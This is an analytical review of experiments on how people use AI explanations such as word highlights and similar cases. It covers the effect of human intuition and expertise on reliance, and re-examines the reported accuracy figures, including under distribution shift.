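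People agreed with the model on 70.64% of the profiles when the features were anonymous and on 54.32% when the features were named. Chacha Chen and colleagues conclude that people rely more on a model when they lack intuition.

This difference depends heavily on the choice of profiles. Chacha Chen and colleagues expected people to think that income rises with both education and age, and that education matters more. The profiles they showed were all of young people with a master's degree or older people who had left education after middle school, and half of the model's predictions contradicted that view. Someone who ignored the model and followed this view would agree with the model 50% of the time. The 54.32% is close to that, so it mostly reflects people with opinions relying on them.

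Of the 136 people who saw named features, 70 held the expected beliefs when asked beforehand. Their agreement with each kind of prediction appears below. The figures for anonymous features are reconstructed from an appendix, which lists percentages for this group that average 45% but appear to be standard deviations. Converting them back to agreement rates gives whole numbers of people for every profile and an average of exactly 70.64%.

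| Highlighted feature | Prediction for a young person with a master's degree | Agreement, named features (%) | Agreement, anonymous features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Above $50,000 | 90.7 | 75.5 |
| Age | Below $50,000 | 25.0 | 79.7 |
| Education | Below $50,000 | 22.1 | 64.6 |
| Age | Above $50,000 | 83.6 | 62.7 |

The predictions for older people with little education were the other way round, and each row combines the two kinds of profile.

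Intuition raised agreement with predictions that fitted it and lowered agreement with those that didn't. If three quarters of the predictions had fitted, instead of half, people with the expected beliefs would have agreed about 71% of the time and people shown anonymous features about 70%, so the 16-point difference between the groups would have almost disappeared.

Chacha Chen and colleagues compared the top and bottom rows, which have identical predictions, to find out whether the highlight itself mattered. People agreed with the prediction 90.71% of the time when the highlight fitted their intuitions and 83.57% when it didn't (p = 0.017). This is the experiment's best comparison, because people who ignored the highlights would have agreed equally often in both cases. However, the effect is small, a difference of 10 decisions out of 140.

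The result may also have little to do with knowing about education and income. With anonymous features, agreement still fell by 12.7 points between the same two rows, even though these people couldn't tell which feature was education. In the bottom row, the explanation is a low number for a high-income prediction or a high number for a low-income one. People may expect high numbers to go with high incomes. This very general intuition about mechanism could explain the result without any belief about which feature is more relevant.

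The groups differed in more than whether they saw the feature names. People with named features first answered questions about how age and education affect income, which may have strengthened their opinions. The others read that a neural network had combined age, education and many other factors into the two features, which may have made the model sound more sophisticated. Comparing experts with novices would vary what people know without changing the display.

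Chacha Chen and colleagues measured agreement rather than accuracy throughout. They made up both the profiles and the predictions, so the experiment can't show whether intuition helped anyone catch a real error.

### Three ways to overrule a model

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues used real models and asked 26 people to think aloud. Half judged people's incomes from a table of facts. The other half read online biographies and chose each person's profession from five options: psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher and professor. Most participants had a technical background.

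After five practice items with feedback, participants judged 16 items alone. They then judged the same 16 again with the model's answer and an explanation. For eight items, the explanation was a set of LIME weights. In the biographies, these appeared as red highlights on words that supported the model's answer and blue highlights on words that counted against it. For the other eight items, participants saw the two most similar cases from the training data, each with the model's answer and the correct one.

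Participants overruled the model in three main ways:

- They had a strong opinion about the answer. One participant who knew that truck drivers can earn well decided to ignore the prediction.
- They objected to how the model used the features. Another participant noticed that it had picked up on "university" but missed "adjunct" in "adjunct clinical lecturer".
- They saw signs that the model was unreliable, for instance that it had misclassified both similar cases.

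Only the objections to features depend on relevance and mechanism. The highlights mark single words, but people who used relevance and mechanism also combined words, inferred facts such as a person's career stage, and noticed the style of writing. A reader may therefore know a lot about a task and still find little in the highlights to apply that knowledge to.

On the biographies, people were 60.0% accurate unaided, 64.4% with highlights and 71.2% with similar cases. The table, recalculated from the published counts of decisions, shows where the gains and losses came from. The unaided scores differ between columns because each column covers different items.

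| Biographies | Highlights (%) | Similar cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model right: accuracy alone | 72.3 | 63.1 |
| Model right: accuracy with help | 89.2 | 84.6 |
| Model wrong: accuracy alone | 43.6 | 51.3 |
| Model wrong: accuracy with help | 23.1 | 48.7 |
| Model wrong, first answer right: still right with help | 41.2 | 75.0 |

With highlights, people gained 11 correct decisions where the model was right and lost 8 where it was wrong. With similar cases, they gained 14 and lost 1. The pattern was similar in the income task, where people were 61.1% accurate alone, 60.6% with feature weights and 71.1% with similar cases.

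The last row of the table is the most relevant to intuition because it covers people who had found the right answer alone before the model gave a wrong one. With highlights, they gave up the right answer in 10 of 17 cases. Valerie Chen and colleagues reviewed what people had said in those ten cases. In three, people admitted that they weren't sure, and in three they found the highlights reasonable. In the other four, they disagreed with the highlights, for instance because the words seemed meaningless, but accepted the model's answer anyway. Task intuition is evidently not always enough to keep people from following a wrong answer, even when they notice that the highlights make no sense.

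Valerie Chen and colleagues argue that highlights disrupted people's own judgement. The colours lie on top of the text, so people saw them before they formed an opinion. One participant described the approach as "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading. Another said the highlights made them "think less", even when the coloured words were uninformative. Similar cases, by contrast, appeared separately from the text, which made it easier to read the biography first. Highlights also drew attention to features people would otherwise have ignored, and some people doubted themselves when they couldn't say how much those features should count.

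This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. No one saw the model's answer without an explanation, so the answer alone might have changed as many minds. The comparison with similar cases is more useful, because people saw the model's answer there too. But it involves only 13 people per task, and the key result is a difference between 7 of 17 decisions and 15 of 20. Valerie Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory and advise readers to look at the trends rather than the p-values.

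People's advantage over the model also depends on how many of its errors they saw. Valerie Chen and colleagues chose items so that the model was right on 62.5% of them, although its normal accuracy on biographies was 75.4%. On this selection, people shown similar cases were 8.7 points more accurate than the model. If people had behaved the same way at the model's normal accuracy, they would have been right on about 75.8% of biographies with similar cases, almost the same as the model, and about 73.0% with highlights, which is below the model's accuracy.

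### Is intuition necessary?

Even people with no intuition about the task can make better decisions with highlights than with no help, because they can use the highlights to infer a prediction they aren't shown. To be more accurate than the model, people need some information about the correct answer that the model's predictions don't contain. They don't have to know this information beforehand, because the display can provide it.

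Similar cases include correct answers, which don't come from the model, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply to them. In the biography task, the model had misclassified both similar cases in ten decisions, and its new answer was wrong in all ten. People answered correctly in nine of them. Even a reader who knew nothing about the task could learn to distrust the model after seeing it get both similar cases wrong. Similar cases also taught some people new clues. One participant rejected "teacher" after noticing that the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did the biographies of two professors.

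Chacha Chen and colleagues recommend building information about $f$ and $z$ into explanations in general. A display might state, for example, that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important word. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, tested a more elaborate version of this idea. They start from the decisions that people make alone, $D$, and ask how much a new piece of information $V$ could add:

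$$R(D \cup V) - R(D)$$

Here $R$ is the best average score an ideal decision-maker could get with the information in brackets. The difference is zero if people already use everything in $V$, or if $V$ is unrelated to the right answer. Guo and colleagues combined this measure with SHAP to find which features contribute most to what a prediction adds to people's knowledge. The calculation uses correct answers and earlier participants' unaided decisions as well as the model.

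In a test of these highlights, 421 people estimated house prices from a table of six features, first alone and then with a model's estimate. Two features, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, were labelled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and shown on an altered scale, so people had little intuition about them. One model used all six features, and its estimates reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points without an explanation, 5.88 points with ordinary SHAP values, and 6.94 points with SHAP values plus highlights on the features that added most to people's knowledge.

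The extra point supports the recommendation, but the new highlights didn't help with every model. Guo and colleagues also tested a model that used only the four named features and so had less to add. With the new highlights, its estimates reduced people's error by 5.31 points. The average reduction across all three displays was 5.96, so the other two must have averaged about 6.3. The new highlights therefore seem to have made the reduction about a point smaller when the model had little information that people lacked.

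People's existing knowledge also limits how much any explanation can add. According to the re-analysis in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, people in Lai and Tan's experiment who saw predictions without explanations used only about a fifth of the available information, so highlights could still add a lot. On Bansal and colleagues' product reviews, the explanations contained little that people hadn't already used, and they changed accuracy by somewhere between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 1.

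## Do experts, and people on familiar tasks, gain more from highlights?

Knowing a task well could make highlights more useful or less. Experts can check the highlighted words against what they know, which should make the model's errors easier to catch. But experts also get more answers right unaided, so highlights have less room to improve their decisions.

Experts with highlights are nearly always more accurate than novices with highlights, because experts start out more accurate. This doesn't show that highlights add more to experts' accuracy. Testing that requires both groups to work with and without highlights. The figures below are invented.

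| | No highlights (%) | Highlights (%) | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50 | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Experts | 85 | 91 | 6 | 40 |

Highlights add more points for novices but remove a larger share of the experts' errors, so who gains more depends on the measure. The experts still end up 31 points ahead. Someone deciding which staff should get a tool would probably count extra correct decisions, while a researcher asking whether knowledge helps people use highlights might prefer the share of errors removed.

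### Trivia experts and novices

In the trivia game Quizbowl, players hear or read a question word by word, starting with the most obscure clue and ending with the easiest. They can buzz at any point to answer. They gain ten points for a correct answer and lose five for a wrong one.

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, gave each player a computer teammate. The program searched Wikipedia and old Quizbowl questions for the document that best matched the words so far, and took its answer from that document. The player decided when to buzz and what to say. Three displays could help:

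- Guesses listed the program's ten most likely answers with their scores.
- Evidence showed passages from the matching documents.
- Highlights marked the words in the question that had produced the match, and the same words in the evidence if it was on screen.

The program switched each display on or off at random for every question, which gave eight combinations and let Feng and Boyd-Graber compare each player's performance across them. The analysis covered 30 enthusiasts from an online forum, who answered 1,983 questions, and 30 Mechanical Turk workers, who answered 600. Feng and Boyd-Graber used a regression to estimate how much each combination changed the chance of a correct answer, allowing for the player, the question and how early the player buzzed.

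Highlights were the single display that helped experts most, while evidence helped novices most. Experts, but not novices, gained an extra benefit from seeing highlights and evidence together. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that experts know when they can safely look away from the question and can quickly tell whether a passage is relevant.

Highlights were the best kind of help for experts, but the three displays together changed experts' accuracy less than novices'. This may be because experts had more confidence in their own answers.

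One question described an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax during the Mexican-American War. The display highlighted those words in the question and in a passage about Thoreau. Three experts who saw the passage named "Civil Disobedience" before the question was half over, while no expert who hadn't seen it answered correctly until 72% of the way through. On another question, three experts rejected the correct answer, Copernicus, despite seeing good evidence for it. A "not" in the passage may have confused them.

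Feng and Boyd-Graber used the timing of people's buzzes to judge how much they followed the program. Without help, novices buzzed much later than experts. With help, they buzzed at about the same point as experts but were still less accurate. In both groups, highlights led people to buzz earlier than any other display did. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the program too much, while experts could ignore its bad suggestions.

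Some novices may have buzzed early to finish sooner, since they had to answer at least twenty questions. They played alone and could wait for the easiest clue without losing any points, whereas experts played against one another and could lose a question by waiting.

The ranking of displays is also uncertain, especially for novices. They gave 600 answers, about 75 per combination, so the difference in accuracy between two combinations has a standard error of roughly 8 percentage points. For experts it is about 4.5 points. The regression reduces this noise somewhat by accounting for differences between players and questions. But it holds the buzzing point constant, so it excludes any benefit from highlights helping people recognise an answer sooner.

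### Learning what to show each player

Three years later, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, had a program learn which displays to show each player. Twenty enthusiasts competed on 144 new questions in a live tournament, and twenty crowdworkers each played 60 questions alone. Everyone could always see the computer's best guess, which now came from a model based on BERT. The program could add other likely answers, evidence, highlights in the question, highlights in the evidence, and a signal called Autopilot that coloured the guess red when the computer recommended buzzing. Highlights in the evidence could appear only when the evidence was shown, which left twenty possible combinations.

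The program was designed to maximise a score called expected wins. A correct answer scores more if it comes early, because it is then more likely to beat an opponent. It is worth 0.3 halfway through a question and only 0.05 at the end.

To choose a combination, the program predicted the player's score with each one. Its predictions used the question, the computer's confidence, the amount of highlighted text and the player's record so far. They were poor at first, so the program also had to try combinations it knew little about. It used LinUCB, a method that picks the combination $c$ with the highest value of

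$$\hat r_c + \alpha\, u_c$$

Here $\hat r_c$ is the predicted score, $u_c$ is its uncertainty, and $\alpha$ sets how much the program experiments. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the program predicts 0.20 for highlights, with an uncertainty of 0.02, and 0.18 for evidence, with an uncertainty of 0.08. It shows evidence, because its total of 0.26 is higher than the 0.22 for highlights. The result makes the next prediction for evidence more certain, so the program will return to highlights unless evidence works better.

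With experts, the program at first ranked other likely answers as the best thing to show. After about 60 questions, its ranking settled on highlights in the question first, then evidence, then other answers. The 2019 study found the same order of usefulness, and the program reached it using only the players' results.

Experts with selected displays scored higher than experts who saw every display, and higher than the computer playing alone. Crowdworkers without explanations did much worse than the computer. Those with selected displays roughly matched it, but did only slightly better than crowdworkers who saw every display.

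These results can't show which group gained more from explanations, because every expert had some. Feng and Boyd-Graber had advertised the tournament as a chance to play with explanations, so they left out the condition without them. Having a program choose the displays does seem to have helped experts more, since experts with chosen displays kept extending their lead over experts who saw everything. But the crowdworkers stopped after 60 questions, about when the program had worked out what to show experts. Each group's twenty people were also split across several conditions, with only about four or five in each, so one strong player could have changed the result.

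### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Other researchers have compared tasks instead of people. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) used two prediction tasks with cases described by tables of facts. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce and fir were the main trees in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first task.

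Wang and Yin wanted to know whether explanations helped people understand a model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it only when it was right. Each person judged 32 cases, first alone and then with the model's prediction. Some people saw only the prediction, and others also saw one of four kinds of explanation. Feature contribution, which shows how each fact affected the prediction, was the closest to signed highlights. The others were the general importance of each feature, similar past cases, and counterfactuals, which describe changes to the facts that would change the prediction.

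Their later article, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, covers three experiments, including a test with a more complex model. On the unfamiliar task, many of the explanations achieved none of the three aims. On the familiar task, feature contribution achieved more of the aims, even with the complex model. The theory of task intuition would predict this, because people can only object to a feature's influence if they have some idea of what it should be.

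But an effect that is significant on one task and not on the other may still be the same size on both. The unfamiliar forest task had fewer participants, so an effect of the same size was less likely to reach significance there. If people were evenly spread over the five conditions, an effect of 0.35 standard deviations would reach significance about 87% of the time on the familiar task and 75% on the forest task. A direct test would compare the two effects.

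Familiarity here also includes what people think they know. Most people have opinions about crime, but these may be wrong. Wang and Yin asked participants how familiar they were with their task, so a closer test would compare people who reported different levels of familiarity, using the same cases.

Prior knowledge may also affect people's opinions of a model more than their decisions. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) changed a model's explanations during an update, again using two tasks, one more familiar to people than the other. The changes did not affect how readily people followed the model's recommendations, but they could affect how much people said they trusted it, partly by changing how well the explanations fitted what people already believed.

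### Familiar tasks on which highlights added little

Almost anyone can tell whether a beer review is favourable. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people working alone judged 82% of the reviews correctly. Accuracy was 89% when people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when the display also highlighted the words supporting the answer. A 95% interval for the effect of the highlights runs from about −2.5 to +0.5 points, so any benefit was tiny.

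Bansal and colleagues tried to improve the highlights in two ways. One version also highlighted words for the opposite answer, in another colour, only when the AI's confidence was low. In the other, a researcher chose the phrases by hand. Neither version made people significantly more accurate than showing them only the AI's answer and confidence, so poor choice of words was probably not the main problem.

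Recognising insults is also a familiar task. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) asked 480 crowdworkers to judge 48 comments each, taken from Wikipedia discussions. About 54 other people had already rated each comment, and the crowdworkers predicted what share of them had called it toxic: less than a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more.

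The highlights marked in red the words that the model identified as toxic. If it predicted low toxicity, it usually marked few words or none. Carton and colleagues deliberately included many comments that the model got wrong, so that people could not become more accurate just by following it. The model was right on only 37.5% of the comments.

| | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with the model (%) | Toxic comments missed (%) | Harmless comments called toxic (%) | Seconds per comment |
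|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 54.4 | 43.2 | 27.6 | 17.9 | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4 | 43.6 | 35.3 | 13.3 | 9.8 |
| Model's answer | 52.5 | 53.5 | 31.5 | 16.0 | 11.9 |
| Model's answer and highlights | 52.4 | 53.3 | 33.7 | 13.9 | 10.0 |

When people could see the model's answer, highlights changed neither their accuracy nor how often they agreed with the model. Carton and colleagues designed the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in accuracy, so it could have missed a small benefit, but the estimated effect was almost exactly zero.

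When people didn't see the model's answer, highlights made them miss more toxic comments and mislabel fewer harmless ones as toxic. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the red words and overlooked toxic content elsewhere. The only clear benefit of highlights was that they removed the delay of about 1.7 seconds per comment caused by seeing the model's answer.

Readers can find the rude words in a short comment without a model's help. According to Carton and colleagues, the hard part may be guessing how other people will react to those words. Highlights don't show this, but written explanations might. In *BiasX* (2023), an experiment with more than 450 participants, free-text explanations helped people recognise subtly toxic posts.

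### Why comparing tasks can't isolate familiarity

Comparing the beer reviews and toxic comments with the hotel reviews seems to show that highlights help most when people know least, but Wang and Yin's results suggest the opposite.

| Task | Possible answers | People alone (%) | Model alone (%) | People with model's answer (%) | People with answer and highlights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews (Lai and Tan) | 2 | 51.1 | 87.0 | 61.9 | 72.5 |
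| Beer reviews (Bansal and colleagues) | 2 | 82 | 84 | 89 | 88 |
| Toxic comments (Carton and colleagues) | 4 | 54.4 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 52.4 |

But the model's accuracy changes from row to row as well. Suppose that highlights only persuade, so that people accept $d$ points more of the model's answers, whether these are right or wrong. If the model's accuracy is $A$ and there are two possible answers, people's accuracy changes by

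$$A\,d - (1 - A)\,d = (2A - 1)\,d$$

Ten points of persuasion would add 7.4 points of accuracy with the 87% accurate hotel-review model, but nothing with a model that is right half of the time. The same highlights could therefore affect readers' behaviour equally in two experiments but look useful in only one. The formula doesn't apply exactly to the toxic comments, which had four possible answers, but persuading people to follow a model less accurate than they are will usually make their decisions worse.

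How much highlights can help also depends on how accurate people already are. Beer-review readers who saw the AI's answer and confidence were already right 89% of the time, which left only 11 points to gain. Hotel-review readers who saw the predicted label had 38 points to gain. Text length may also matter, because highlights can save a lot of searching in a long document but very little in a short comment.

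Results can differ even between two equally familiar tasks. Bansal and colleagues tested both beer reviews and book reviews, using the same kind of model, and the AI was right on 84% of the reviews in each task. When the AI was wrong, highlighting the words for its answer made people less accurate on beer reviews than showing its confidence alone, but about 5 percentage points more accurate on book reviews. The AI was wrong on only eight reviews in each task, so the particular reviews could explain much of this difference.

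Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less. About 30% of the book-review participants whose comments they analysed said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews. But they also say that the AI's errors overlapped more with people's own errors on book reviews, which is hard to reconcile with people easily spotting the AI's mistakes.

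Their third task, law-school admission questions, differs in even more ways. Each question had four possible answers and took about a minute, compared with 17 seconds for a review. The explanations were written arguments instead of highlights. Bansal and colleagues say they did not test whether expertise changes the effect of explanations, and they suggest giving the same task to experts and laypeople.

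If experts and novices worked on the same texts with the same model, experts would still be more accurate unaided, so the gap between person and model would differ between the groups. One solution is to compare the groups on items that both find equally hard. Another is to compare each person's results across topics. A Quizbowl player may know a lot about opera and nothing about chemistry, so researchers could check whether highlights help that player more on opera questions. The player's motivation and experience with the display would then be the same for both topics.

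### Studies with professional tasks

Conferences rely on senior academics to match submitted papers with suitable reviewers. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a test of highlights in which other people stood in for the academics on a simplified version of this task. Most people who saw highlights believed the highlights helped, but they made significantly worse decisions. Real reviewers might have done better, since they would know more about the papers' subjects.

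A more recent study, *CARE* (2026), did use professionals, but only three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper. It presents a tool that checks AI-written medical summaries and flags important sentences from the source that a summary leaves out. When the clinicians reviewed summaries, the share of omissions identified rose from 50.4% without these flags to 79.0% with them.

Much of this gain arises because the study counts an omission as identified if the tool flags it, even if the clinician does nothing about it. The clinicians' own detection of omissions rose by 9.9 points, which was not significant. They themselves marked only 52.2% of the flagged sentences. Leaving a flagged sentence unmarked could be a mistake or good judgement, depending on whether the sentence belonged in the summary.

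Comparing senior and junior professionals on the same tool comes closer to testing expertise. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) compared nine senior and seven junior clinicians, although their tool displayed patient data and risk trends instead of highlighted text. Junior clinicians tended to use the tool to organise their analysis, while senior clinicians spent extra time checking and criticising the tool. If experts treat highlights in the same way, a study that measures only speed could make highlights seem useless for experts.

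The tool reduced workload by about the same amount for junior and senior clinicians, by 5.8 and 6.0 points respectively on a scale from 0 to 100. The paper reports that it helped juniors in particular, because only their reduction was statistically significant. That difference in significance probably reflects how much individuals varied.

Some highlights may be useful without much expertise. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), people judged whether statements were consistent with a non-disclosure agreement, and highlights marked passages that had influenced a model's answer. The most common theme in their comments (49.1%) was that the highlights had pointed them to relevant text. Another 10.1% concerned irrelevant or misleading highlights, but these could be useful too. One participant rejected the model's answer because the highlighted sentence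 showed that the agreement didn't discuss the statement at all.

This participant could find the error by reading the sentence. No sentence in a hotel review settles whether the writer stayed there, so to check the model, a reader needs to know what real and invented reviews are like. Expertise may therefore matter less when the answer is in the text.

### Highlights in language models' answers

Language models can also highlight their own answers. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted models to repeat a question with tags around its key facts, then write a step-by-step answer with tags wherever it used those facts. The interface turned the tags into coloured highlights. The model writes the tags as part of its text, so they are not feature attributions. They show which facts the model cites, which may differ from the facts that influenced its answer.

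Nguyen and colleagues recruited 63 university students to test whether the coloured highlights help people check answers. Each student judged whether ten answers to arithmetic or reading-comprehension questions were correct, with at most two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and the others saw the same answers without them.

| | Highlights | No highlights |
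|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 47.3 | 62.4 |
| Judged correctly when the model was right (%) | 84.5 | 78.8 |
| Judged correctly when the model was wrong (%) | 54.8 | 72.2 |

Students with highlights were about a quarter faster, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without highlights. They were also 5.7 points more accurate on right answers, but the evidence for this gain is weaker than the evidence for the harm. If the groups were about equal in size, the gain is less than one standard error, while the 17.4-point loss on wrong answers is about 2.6 standard errors.

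Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve accuracy overall in practice, because models are right more often than wrong. With these figures, that holds if the model's accuracy $A$ satisfies

$$5.7\,A > 17.4\,(1 - A)$$

which means that $A$ must be above about 75%. Current models easily exceed this on school arithmetic. For a model with 90% accuracy, the students' overall accuracy would be about 81.5% with highlights and 78.2% without.

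But someone who accepted every answer from that model without reading it would be right 90% of the time. People check answers to catch errors, and the highlights made them worse at this even though the task was familiar.

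## Do the gains survive when test items differ from the model's training data?

Nearly all of these experiments tested people on items that resembled the model's training data. Under distribution shift, a model usually makes more mistakes, so it might help people less. But people might also contribute more, because there are more errors to catch and a change that confuses a model may not confuse a person.

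In 2021, Liu and colleagues tested whether the gains survive distribution shift, using three tasks and 3,888 participants. Help with a text task stayed useful under shift, though probably less so. Help with two tasks about defendants made no measurable difference with or without a shift. Assisted people came closer to the model's accuracy under shift but never significantly exceeded it. The highlights always appeared with the predicted label, so the experiments measured their combined effect.

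### How to build an out-of-distribution test set

In the text task, people guessed a person's profession from a short online biography. The five options, which included surgeon and teacher, were the same as in Valerie Chen and colleagues' think-aloud study. The other two tasks used tables of seven facts about a defendant. In one, which used a US Department of Justice dataset called ICPSR, people predicted whether the defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. In the other, which used a dataset called COMPAS, they predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years.

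Liu and colleagues split each dataset by one attribute, trained a linear classifier on items from one side of the split, and tested it on both sides.

| Task | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 281 characters or more | Under 281 characters |
| Pretrial release (ICPSR) | Aged 25 or over | Under 25 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Aged 26 or over | Under 26 |

The attribute had to make sense to people, which ruled out attributes such as the number of punctuation marks. Its values had to be spread evenly enough to allow several splits. The model also had to be noticeably less accurate on the items it had not trained on. Liu and colleagues rejected gender because splitting by it changed the model's accuracy by only 3 points on biographies and 1 point on the ICPSR data. They then sorted the items into ten equal bins by length or age and chose the split that lowered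 the model's accuracy the most.

They widened the gap again when they picked the test items. From five random draws of 180 in-distribution and 180 out-of-distribution items, they used the one with the largest difference in the model's accuracy. For biographies, this difference would vary by chance between draws, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. The largest of five values is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing it would typically add about 5 points. The model's measured drop in accuracy on biographies was only 7.5 points, so the true drop may have been much smaller.

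Comparisons between groups of people are still fair, because everyone judged items from the same pool. But Liu and colleagues selected the shift to make the model perform worse, so the experiments can't show how much harm an ordinary shift would do.

Each task had 1,296 participants from Mechanical Turk, 216 in each of six conditions. Everyone judged ten random in-distribution and ten random out-of-distribution items.

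| Condition | Help during training | Help during the prediction phase |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | None | None |
| Static training only | Static | None |
| Static throughout | Static | Static |
| Interactive training only | Interactive | None |
| Interactive, then static | Interactive | Static |
| Interactive throughout | Interactive | Interactive |

Static help showed people the predicted label and signed highlights. In a biography, the program coloured the ten words with the largest weights, pink if they counted toward the predicted profession and blue if they counted against it. Interactive help also let people change the input and see how the prediction changed. People who got help trained on five or six examples chosen with SP-LIME, while unaided people saw two examples without help from the model.

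### Why the gap between people and model shrank

The table compares unaided people with the model on the same items. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Task | People, in | Model, in | Gap, in | People, out | Model, out | Gap, out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 63.5 | 84.1 | 20.6 | 68.4 | 76.6 | 8.2 |
| Pretrial release (ICPSR) | 60.9 | 68.4 | 7.5 | 55.9 | 55.0 | −0.9 |
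| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 60.0 | 65.5 | 5.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 1.6 |

The model's lead shrank in all three tasks, but for different reasons. If $M$ is the model's accuracy and $P$ is people's, the lead shrinks by

$$(M_{\text{in}} - M_{\text{out}}) + (P_{\text{out}} - P_{\text{in}})$$

On biographies, the model got 7.5 points worse and people got 4.9 points better, so the difference between them changed by 12.4 points. About 60% of that change came from the model. On the ICPSR data, both got worse, but the model lost 13.4 points and people lost 5.0, a change of 8.4 points in the difference. Both also got worse on the COMPAS data, where the model lost 9.4 points and people lost 5.5, a change of 3.9 points.

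A smaller gap between people and the model is therefore not always an improvement. On the ICPSR data, people caught up with the model only because its accuracy fell to 55.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. People were also about 5 points less accurate on young defendants. They had no reason to find these defendants unfamiliar, so the cases were probably harder for anyone to predict.

The reason people did better on short biographies is less obvious. Perhaps a short biography mostly states what the person does, with fewer details to distract the reader. The choice of biographies could also explain part of the difference. The share of people who get a biography right could plausibly vary across biographies with a standard deviation of 25 points. The difference between two random sets of 180 biographies would then have a standard error of about 2.6 points, which makes the rise of 4.9 points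 slightly less than two standard errors.

### What happened to the benefit of assistance

On in-distribution biographies, all three groups with real-time assistance were significantly more accurate than unaided people (p < 0.001). On out-of-distribution biographies, all but the group that trained with interactive help and then worked with static help were still significantly more accurate. In the two tasks about defendants, the six conditions did not differ significantly in either distribution.

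On biographies, most of the significant gains from assistance remained under distribution shift. The other two tasks showed no significant gains even without the shift, so these results don't support the claim that the gains vanish under it.

The benefit on biographies did probably shrink, but it would have done so even if people had used the help in exactly the same way. Suppose that assisted people adopt the model's answer on a random share $p$ of the items and otherwise do as well as unaided people. The benefit is then

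$$p\,(M - P)$$

If $p$ is 0.4, assistance adds 8.2 points in-distribution but only 3.3 out-of-distribution. The model's lead was smaller on short biographies, so people had less to gain from following the model.

A smaller benefit is also harder to detect. With 216 people per group and ten items each, two groups had to differ by roughly 4 or 5 points to pass the corrected test that Liu and colleagues used. Assisted people could reach that threshold by closing about a quarter of the gap between unaided people and the model in-distribution, but they had to close about half of it out-of-distribution. Two assisted groups did so, which suggests that assistance was still working fairly well. The third group's failure to pass the test is weak evidence that it had lost the benefit.

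Only unaided people were significantly more accurate on short biographies than on long ones, while every other group was about equally accurate on both. The benefit of assistance thus seems to have shrunk under distribution shift mainly because people needed less help, not because assisted people made more mistakes.

Liu and colleagues focused mainly on the accuracy gain, which compares the accuracy of assisted people with that of the model. In-distribution, the gain was significantly negative in every condition of every task. Out-of-distribution, it was generally closer to zero but still significantly negative on biographies. It was slightly positive in four of the six conditions on the ICPSR data and in one on the COMPAS data, but never significantly. One of the four ICPSR conditions was the unaided group, so its positive value can't be credited to assistance.

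Bansal and colleagues had suggested that complementary performance is most likely when people and the model are about equally accurate. Their accuracy was similar for out-of-distribution ICPSR defendants, and Liu and colleagues conclude that similar accuracy is not enough to produce complementary performance. But this was a hard test of the idea, because both the people and the model were only 5 or 6 points better than guessing, so neither could contribute much.

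Later evidence suggests that it matters more whether people outperform the model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. People and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people, but did better than either alone when people were better. If this pattern holds, complementary performance would become likely only if a shift were severe enough for people to clearly outperform the model. None of Liu and colleagues' three shifts had this effect.

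### Opposite patterns of agreement

Liu and colleagues expected people to agree with the model less often under distribution shift, especially when the model was wrong. This happened with the defendants but not with the biographies. The table shows how agreement changed from in-distribution to out-of-distribution items across the six conditions.

| | Biographies | ICPSR | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
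| All predictions | Usually slightly higher, significant in one condition | Lower in all six | Lower in four |
| Correct predictions | Higher in five | Lower in five | No significant change |
| Wrong predictions | No significant change in five | Lower in all six | Lower in three |

People came closer to the model's accuracy on the ICPSR data because they agreed with fewer of its wrong predictions, and on biographies because they agreed with more of its correct ones. Overreliance on biographies did not fall in any group that could see the predicted label, even though people have strong intuitions about professions and should have been in a good position to notice when the model weighted a word badly.

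Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to confidence. In their view, people feel sure of themselves when they read a long biography and overrule the model even when it is right. A short biography gives them less to go on, so they accept the model's answer. Predicting what a defendant will do is harder, and people may help there by noticing the model's more obvious mistakes.

A problem with this explanation is that half of the groups never saw the model's answers during the prediction phase, yet they showed much the same patterns. Unaided people agreed with fewer of the model's wrong predictions about young defendants (p < 0.001) and with more of its correct predictions about short biographies (p < 0.001). They could not have been accepting or overruling the model's advice, so their own judgements must have coincided with the model's more or less often.

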